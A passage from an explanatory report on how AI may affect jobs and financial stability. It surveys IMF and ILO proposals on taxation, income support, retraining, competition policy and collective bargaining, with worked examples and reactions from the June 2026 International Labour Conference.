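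Banks have some protection because much of the lending to AI-related firms comes from other institutions. The ECB does not consider euro area banks' direct exposure material, but warns that losses could still reach them through their strong links with non-bank lenders. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average private credit fund had only about 5 per cent of its loans in AI-related firms. They estimate that total private credit to such firms, which exceeded 200 billion dollars, could reach 300 to 600 billion by 2030.

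They also found that AI-related firms pay almost the same interest on these loans as other borrowers, although their share prices imply exceptional profits. In their view, either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much. But both groups could be right. Shareholders may pay a high price for a small chance of enormous profits, while lenders care mainly about the chance of default because they receive the same interest however high profits rise.

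### Whether job losses and an AI bust can coincide

The IMF's two scenarios lead to financial trouble for nearly opposite reasons. In the baseline scenario, data centres expand throughout 2026, but investors lose confidence in 2027 because AI earns too little, and firms that borrowed to finance data centres come under financial strain. In the runaway scenario, firms adopt AI so quickly that displaced workers cannot repay their loans. If AI earns too little because few firms use it, it will not displace many workers either. The losses from the two scenarios should therefore not simply be added together.

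Job losses and financial stress could still coincide if competition keeps the price of AI low. In the insurance example, if the price is close to AI's running cost, insurers replace their clerks, but developers have nothing left to repay the loans they took out to train their models. A dominant developer could charge more and repay its lenders. Concentration can therefore make existing AI debt safer, even though the race to become dominant encourages excessive borrowing.

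Job losses could also add to financial stress, since AI firms would lose sales if displaced workers and their families spent less. An investment bust in 2027 would leave banks and governments less able to cope if large job losses followed a few years later. But it would also slow the construction of data centres, which could delay those job losses.

### What could break the chain

Slow adoption gives workers time to move to other jobs and governments time to adjust their taxes. It helps investors less, because loans for data centres fall due whether or not customers are ready to use AI.

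New demand would help both workers and investors. If cheaper insurance leaves households with more money to spend elsewhere, other employers may hire the former clerks, who can then keep repaying their loans. The IMF's data on Asian job advertisements lend some support to this, because the hiring gap between exposed and other occupations stopped widening as employers began to ask for new AI skills. It is too early to tell whether new demand would keep up with the much faster adoption in the runaway scenario.

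Government support can keep a temporary loss of income from becoming a default. Suppose a displaced worker needs 3,500 dollars a month for living costs and loan payments and has 6,000 dollars in savings. With an unemployment benefit of 2,000 dollars a month, the savings last four months. With a benefit of 2,750 dollars, they last eight months, which may be long enough to find another job. For a million such workers, the higher benefit costs 9 billion dollars more a year.

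Many governments would have to borrow that money. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers have much less room to support the economy after a shock than in the past. According to the BIS, advanced economies' deficits, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 per cent of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1 per cent over the previous two decades.

With interest rate r, growth rate g and a deficit before interest of p, public debt d as a percentage of GDP changes from one year to the next as follows:

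next year's debt = d × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

If a government has debt of 100 per cent of GDP and a deficit of 1.9 per cent of GDP before interest payments, its debt ratio rises by about 0.9 percentage points in a year when it pays 3 per cent interest and the economy grows by 4 per cent. If it pays 4 per cent and the economy grows by 3 per cent, the ratio rises by about 2.9 points.

Optimism about AI could raise interest rates before the growth investors expect arrives, which would make support for displaced workers more expensive just when they need it. In April, Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in real interest rates that investors expected very rapid growth from AI. Government bond yields have since risen, but Vamvakidis and Wu attribute this mainly to energy prices, inflation and worries about public debt.

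## What the ILO and the IMF propose, and the case for and against it

The IMF's proposals are most detailed on taxes and income support, and the ILO's on labour standards and collective bargaining. Both organisations warn about market concentration, but neither has worked out a competition policy.

### Tax rules that favour software over staff

Tax rules can encourage automation even if no government intended it. Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, an IMF staff discussion note, looked for this bias by comparing the marginal effective tax rates on different assets. The rate measures how far tax raises the return an investment must earn to break even:

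marginal effective tax rate = (required return before tax − return after tax) / required return before tax

Suppose investors want a 5 per cent return after tax. If an office building has to earn 6.25 per cent before tax to provide that return, its effective tax rate is 20 per cent. If software has to earn only 5.25 per cent, its effective tax rate is about 5 per cent, and the tax system favours software by about 15 percentage points.

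Most of the 85 economies in the data have the opposite bias and tax purchased software and computer hardware more heavily than buildings. This is especially common in developing economies. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong tend to favour software and hardware. Part of the reason is the timing of deductions. A US tax reform that took effect in 2018 let companies deduct the full cost of software and hardware in the year they bought them, so they received the tax saving at once instead of over several years.

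The bias matters because software tends to replace labour, whereas machinery tends to complement it. Brollo and colleagues cite an estimated elasticity of substitution of 1.7 between software and labour, which implies that firms use about 17 per cent more software per worker when it becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. The economists recommend that countries reconsider tax breaks that favour labour-replacing assets, and that countries with much higher taxes on AI investment consider whether those taxes hold back productivity. Georgieva likewise wrote in October 2026 that tax systems should neither excessively favour nor impede automation.

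The IMF economists acknowledge that a tax category such as "software" is too broad to separate a program that replaces clerks from one that helps them. Treating software and buildings equally avoids this problem because tax officials do not have to decide which programs replace people. But it would probably have only a modest effect. Among countries that changed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median reform favoured software by 0.8 percentage points and hardware by 3. An insurer that can cut the cost of handling a claim from 10 dollars to 4 will buy the AI system with or without that tax advantage.

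### The case against a special tax on AI or robots

Economists usually argue that taxes should not change how firms produce. If an insurer can process a claim for 4 dollars with AI or 10 dollars with a clerk, a tax of 7 dollars on each claim AI processes would keep the clerk employed but waste 6 dollars per claim. The government could instead let the insurer use AI, tax part of the gain and support the clerk.

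This argument is weaker when dismissals impose costs on other people. Suppose AI processes a claim for 9 dollars, saving the insurer 1 dollar, while the clerk's unemployment costs society the equivalent of 2 dollars per claim. The switch leaves the country 1 dollar worse off per claim, and a tax of 2 dollars per claim would prevent it. The same tax would not stop an insurer from adopting AI that processes a claim for 4 dollars. Research cited in the IMF note supports such a tax during a transition but not in the long run.

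Brollo and colleagues tested the idea in a model with two sectors, both of which can replace workers with automated capital. They assumed a large advance in automation in one sector. Employment in that sector falls by 20 per cent over about 15 years, while wages across the economy end up about 15 per cent higher. Unemployment rises temporarily because workers need time to change sectors.

The economists then compared two ways of paying for unemployment benefits during the transition, a temporary tax on automation and a tax on labour income. The automation tax limits the rise in unemployment more, but wages are lower because productivity grows less. It reduces welfare when changing sectors is fairly easy, but improves welfare when changing is very difficult, even if the government places no value on redistribution.

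Despite this result, Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI, mainly for practical reasons. Tax officials would have to identify which systems replace labour, and companies could relabel them or run them from another country. An insurer, for example, could buy claims processing as an online service from abroad and own no taxable AI.

Estimates for robots also offer little guidance on the right rate for a tax on AI. One study puts the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's price, on the grounds that it would protect lower-paid workers. Generative AI affects many well-paid workers, so taxing it could widen or narrow wage inequality.

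The IMF's position has changed little since 2024. Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to avoid "blunt" robot taxes in both workshop scenarios, including the one with rapid job losses. In the ILO report, Houngbo mentions robot taxes, levies on digital platforms and taxes on digital profits as options under discussion for financing social protection, but recommends none of them.

### Taxing capital income and rents

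Both IMF notes recommend taxing the income that AI generates instead of the technology. In the early 1980s advanced economies taxed labour and capital income at similar average rates, but by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher. If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, this gap will cost governments revenue. Emerging and developing economies, by contrast, generally tax capital income at a higher rate than labour income.

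Taxing capital also affects inequality, because a small share of people receive most capital income. In European countries the top 10 per cent of recipients get 60 to 95 per cent of capital income, while the top 10 per cent of earners get 20 to 30 per cent of labour income. Brollo and colleagues recommend stronger corporate taxes, fuller taxation of capital gains and better use of the financial information that countries exchange. The workshop note puts more weight on taxing individuals' capital income.

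For market power, the more relevant proposal is an additional tax on excess profits, which would apply to firms in general, not only AI companies. Suppose a developer has invested 10 billion dollars and needs a return of 8 per cent, or 800 million a year. If it earns 3 billion, the remaining 2.2 billion is economic rent, and a 30 per cent tax on it raises 660 million. A competitor that earns only 800 million owes no additional tax, so the tax does not discourage ordinary investment.

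In practice, large profits may also be a reward for risk. In the earlier example of a race for dominance, four developers each spend 20 billion dollars for a one-in-four chance of winning a market worth 100 billion. A 30 per cent tax on the winner's gain of 80 billion takes 24 billion. This reduces the expected prize from 25 billion to 19 billion, less than the cost of competing. If the government also refunds 30 per cent of what the losers spent, the expected value is 23.5 billion, so the investment is still worthwhile. A tax without refunds would discourage some investment in AI, though this could be an advantage if developers are borrowing too much to compete.

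Companies can also move profits to low-tax countries, especially when their main assets are software and patents. Brollo and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a common approach, and they expect the global minimum tax on companies to reduce tax competition. Countries that mainly buy AI depend most on such cooperation, because the suppliers' profits arise elsewhere. Houngbo likewise calls for progress on the proposed United Nations tax convention.

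Taxes may still need to rise even if AI speeds up growth. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examined how AI could affect the US federal budget. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. In the first of their four scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt in 2056 is then 39 percentage points lower than officially projected.

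About 30 of those 39 points come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Existing pensions, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues point out that governments have usually let much of their spending keep pace with GDP, so the improvement may be partly illusory. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. In their most disruptive scenario, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They do not estimate how likely this scenario is, but they consider taxing capital and spreading its ownership as possible responses.

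### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance gives people time to look for work that suits them instead of taking the first job available. Brollo and colleagues looked for this effect in US commuting zones where factories installed robots between 2000 and 2007. In states with more generous benefits, robots reduced wages by about two-thirds less than in other states. The robots' effect on employment was the same in both groups of states.

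The comparison controls for the local population, industry and competition from Chinese imports, but generous states may also have had higher minimum wages or stronger unions. The comparison is also about factory robots, which mainly affected workers without degrees. An accountant with savings may depend less on benefits than those workers did.

Higher benefits cost money and can discourage people from looking for work. The IMF economists therefore prefer an increase that ends when unemployment falls. In their model, the increase takes effect once unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above normal, and adds 0.6 points to the replacement rate (benefits as a share of previous pay) for each point above normal. If unemployment is normally 5 per cent and rises to 7, a replacement rate of 50 per cent becomes 51.2. This rule produced higher welfare than a permanent increase of 1 point.

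A rule tied to total unemployment could miss the people AI has affected most so far, because weaker hiring of young people hardly changes the national unemployment rate. Many new entrants cannot claim benefits anyway, because most schemes require a minimum period of contributions. In his report, Houngbo argues more explicitly that social protection should also support first-time jobseekers. Governments could do this with a basic payment linked to job search or training, although general taxes would have to fund it.

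Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If a clerk who earned 4,000 dollars a month takes a job at 3,000, a scheme that covers half the difference for two years would add 500 dollars a month to the new wage during that time. This encourages people to accept work sooner and may suit older workers who would gain little from retraining. The United States has offered it to workers over 50 in certain industries severely affected by imports.

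Employers might respond to wage insurance by offering lower wages, since the government makes up part of the lost pay. A time limit on the payments reduces this problem because workers will eventually have to live on the wage alone. Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* recommends wage insurance, but its example, Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, is a different kind of scheme. *Kurzarbeit* subsidises shorter working hours so that firms can keep their staff in a recession. It works best when demand will return. If AI has permanently replaced a clerk's work, the subsidy only postpones the job loss. The article also cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession, which is a reason to set up support before the next one.

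### Retraining when the new occupation may shrink too

Both organisations recommend retraining. Brollo and colleagues cite US programmes that trained people for particular industries, such as health care and transport, and raised their earnings by 14 to 38 per cent the following year. The gains persisted. In the IMF model, adding training to temporary benefits shortens the period of high unemployment.

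These programmes worked when the occupations people trained for still needed staff. Participants in the IMF workshop doubted that this would continue. Barhoumi and colleagues write in a footnote that reskilling may be less reliable when the target occupations are on a "shrinking horizon".

Suppose training as a bookkeeper costs a clerk 20,000 dollars in fees and lost pay, and the new job pays 5,000 dollars more a year. The training pays for itself after four years. If AI takes over the new job after three, the clerk has lost 5,000 dollars and must start again. A government that pays the fees protects the clerk from part of the loss but does not make the training more useful.

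Houngbo shares some of this doubt. He warns that training not linked to employers' demand can raise expectations, particularly among young people, without leading to jobs. The report proposes shorter courses, a role for employers and unions in choosing skills, and training combined with investment that creates jobs. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly suggest public investment in work that is harder to automate.

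These answers are reasonable, but they depend on forecasts of which occupations will last. Short courses limit the loss if a forecast is wrong. Training people for jobs that employers have already committed to fill would reduce the risk further. For workers close to retirement, Brollo and colleagues suggest that governments compare retraining with alternatives such as early retirement.

### Income support less tied to a job

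Contributions from wages fund many benefits, which becomes a problem if fewer people have steady jobs. Houngbo proposes that entitlements belong to the person rather than to a particular job, so that a worker who moves between an insurer, a digital platform and self-employment keeps them. The worker may still need a record of contributions.

Barhoumi and colleagues go further and recommend safety nets that are less tied to employment and that governments could expand quickly. In more extreme cases, they expect pressure to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In 2024 Brollo and colleagues did not yet consider this desirable, because job losses were not widespread and existing programmes protected people at lower cost.

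The difference in cost can be large. Paying 500 dollars a month to each of 10 million adults costs 60 billion dollars a year, while paying it only to the 1.5 million with the lowest incomes costs 9 billion.

The cheaper programme may miss people who need it. Some people do not apply because the forms are complicated or they feel ashamed, and a clerk who lost a job last month may still look well paid in last year's tax records. Better administrative data would help, as both organisations suggest. A universal payment would become easier to justify if job losses spread so widely that officials could no longer identify those affected.

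Earlier US evidence supports helping people who do fall into poverty. Brollo and colleagues report that one additional robot per thousand workers raised the local poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, but that most of this increase did not occur where cash assistance was relatively generous.

Poorer countries have less social protection to expand. Almost half of the unemployed in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, but very few do in most emerging and developing economies, where many people work informally. Digital payments can reach these workers, although Houngbo notes that reaching more people costs more.

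### Keeping models, data and compute open to rivals

Barhoumi and colleagues call for government intervention to preserve "contestability in models, data, and compute". A market is contestable if new firms can enter and win customers when existing ones charge too much. The note does not say which practices governments should ban or how they should open these markets.

The ILO report has even less detail, and Houngbo ends by asking what role competition policy should play. Georgieva recommends more private risk capital, simpler taxes and better insolvency rules so that firms can enter and leave markets easily. These measures would help an application start-up more than a developer that cannot get enough chips.

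Competition authorities would have to turn the general aim into specific decisions, such as limiting the fees cloud companies charge customers for moving data, requiring them to offer independent developers the same terms as their own developers, or reviewing investments that give a cloud company influence over a model developer. In each case they would need to define the market and show how the practice harms customers. Good data on market shares and developers' costs are scarce, so they would probably have to use their legal powers to obtain company records.

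Forced access can discourage investment, because a company may not build a data centre if competitors can use it at cost. Authorities could reduce this risk by first addressing practices that make switching harder, such as exclusive contracts and high data-transfer fees. They would also need to look at a supplier's charges together, because Athey and Scott Morton's model shows that a company can raise one fee when a regulator caps another.

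The IMF also suggests public or shared AI capacity. Barhoumi and colleagues propose shared infrastructure or "public good" models for small firms that lack finance. Brollo and colleagues mention a "distributed CERN", an international research network modelled on Europe's particle physics laboratory. They think public money is needed more for basic research, public services and infrastructure in poorer countries than for general AI innovation in advanced economies, where private investment is plentiful.

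A government that trained its own model could find it outdated within months. It could instead host an existing open-weight model. This would give small firms another supplier, but the government would still have to buy or rent chips in a concentrated market.

According to the IMF workshop note, rules on AI should also avoid placing the heaviest burden on small firms. Exempting them would leave gaps, because hiring software can discriminate against applicants at a small firm as easily as at a large one. Houngbo asks whether technology suppliers should share responsibility with the employers who use their systems. If 1,000 small firms buy the same software and an audit costs 50,000 dollars, one audit of the supplier would work out to 50 dollars per firm. Each firm would still have to check how it used the software.

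Competition policy and taxes on rent affect customers differently. If an AI company charges an insurer 9 dollars for a service that costs 4 dollars to provide, a tax can take part of the 5-dollar rent, but the insurer still pays 9. Competition can lower the price and, eventually, insurance premiums. The lower price also makes AI attractive to more employers, so support for displaced workers becomes more important.

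### Bargaining over how employers introduce AI

Houngbo's agenda for 2026 consists of rights, employment and skills, social protection, and social dialogue. Social dialogue means negotiation, consultation and the exchange of information between employers, workers and sometimes governments. Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference* reports that Houngbo also wants workers to share in productivity gains through higher wages.

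At an insurer, this could mean telling staff what a new claims system does and what data it collects before managers install it. The union and the insurer might then agree on retraining, limits on monitoring and using part of the savings to raise pay. Houngbo suggests AI committees or ethics councils to bring technical expertise into such talks. Existing labour standards cover discrimination, safety and collective dismissals, but do not explicitly address algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work.

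Staff know what a formal job description leaves out, so involving them can improve the system as well as protect them. The IMF's German results also suggest that bargaining need not reduce employment, since new skills had a better effect on employment where unions had been stronger. Neither point proves that bargaining over AI will work in general. The German data cover all new skills, not only those related to AI, and Houngbo acknowledges that national and sectoral dialogue on AI is rare and mostly European.

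Bargaining may protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who do not. In the IMF workshop's scenario of slow adoption, unions and licensing rules help older workers keep their positions, while younger workers are more likely to be displaced. For example, an insurer that has promised not to dismiss clerks can still stop hiring graduates. Agreements could also cover trainee places, but a union that represents current staff may not give them priority.

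Many workers also have no effective right to bargain. Dawn's *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN* (2026) cites an International Trade Union Confederation index showing restrictions on collective bargaining in 80 per cent of countries. Employers may lack information too, because they often buy AI systems whose workings the supplier does not disclose.

Agreement between the two sides is possible. In April 2026, employers, workers and governments adopted the ILO's first joint conclusions on AI in manufacturing after five days of talks. The conclusions contain recommendations, which do not bind employers the way a ratified Convention binds a state.

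### The response at the June 2026 Conference

Employers' delegates welcomed dialogue but stressed costs and skills. Tan (2026), in *Plenary Speech by SNEF President Mr Tan Hee Teck*, commended Houngbo's report on behalf of Singapore's employers and described the high costs and skills gaps that small firms face when they adopt AI. Refalo (2026), speaking for Malta's employers in *114th International Labour Conference*, argued that a flexible labour market is necessary but should not weaken job security or working conditions.

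Refalo also attributed to the ILO an estimate that 186 million people may be jobless in 2026 because of AI. That estimate does not fit Houngbo's report, which finds that AI is changing tasks more than it is eliminating jobs on a large scale.

Workers' delegates put more emphasis on power and how the gains are divided. K Thanaletchimi, president of Singapore's National Trades Union Congress, called for every worker to share in the gains from AI (Union of Security Employees, 2026). Lily Chang of the Canadian Labour Congress said workers must be partners in decisions about the future of work, and warned against attempts to weaken collective bargaining and the right to strike (Canadian Labour Congress, *Canada’s unions take concerns over AI and labour rights to global stage*, 2026).

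*ILO Conference 2026* (2026), by the campaign group International Young Christian Workers, describes an Indonesian driver, Erson, who works under algorithmic management. He earns less than 5 dollars a day on a platform that gives lower priority to drivers who cannot afford its uniform. The group called for regulation of such systems and for social protection that includes platform workers.

The Conference also adopted a binding Convention on platform work, a sector where software already manages people. There are more than 150 million platform workers, according to *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) by IndustriALL, a global union federation. eTrade for all (2026) reports that the Convention applies to them regardless of how national law classifies their employment. According to Digital Watch, the draft included provisions on the automated systems that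 platforms use.

Governments were divided over the Conference's texts. In the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), the member states called the Convention a crucial step but regretted that the procedure had not reflected the usual dialogue between governments, employers and workers. IndustriALL reported that the United States had tried and failed to weaken language on gender equality and social dialogue in the Conference's conclusions. Among employers, the World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) called the Convention balanced but said it lacked some provisions the private employment services industry had wanted.

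### Labour-market flexibility and negotiated protection

The IMF and the ILO agree on much of the support workers need, including skills training, stronger social protection and help in moving between jobs. They also agree that countries need to cooperate on tax. They differ more on how freely employers should be able to replace staff.

Georgieva wants to keep labour markets flexible so that firms can recruit the people they need, and wants governments to support those who lose their jobs. An article carried by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, similarly warns that policies that delay adjustment could slow growth and increase inequality. Houngbo wants workers to influence the change before it happens. In *Strengthening Institutions for Decent Work Amid Global Uncertainty and Persistent Challenges*, a statement to the IMF's ministerial committee, Houngbo (2025) called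 stronger labour institutions essential for inclusive development.

Suppose an insurer no longer needs 60 of its 100 clerks. Under a flexible system, it dismisses them quickly. If each receives 12,000 dollars in benefits while looking for work, taxpayers pay 720,000 dollars. Under a negotiated agreement, the insurer might keep them for a year, retrain 40 for other posts and compensate the other 20. The insurer then pays more of the cost and has a reason to introduce AI more slowly.

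Economic theory gives some support to both approaches. Brollo and colleagues note that dismissals impose costs on society that the employer does not pay, which is an argument for charging firms that lay people off. But such charges can also discourage hiring and lower productivity, so they consider them less desirable in the long run.

The IMF's documents differ in how strongly they favour flexibility. Barhoumi and colleagues describe unions and sectoral bargaining as a potentially vital way for workers to participate in decisions about AI. They also suggest changing labour contracts so that workers share more of the gains, which could reduce resistance to the technology. Among employers, Refalo's position is close to a compromise between the two organisations.

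The approaches can work together if agreements help staff move to new work instead of guaranteeing their current jobs. For example, an agreement could let the insurer close its claims department if it gave early notice, paid for training and kept some entry-level jobs open. This is harder where governments cannot afford unemployment benefits and workers cannot bargain freely.
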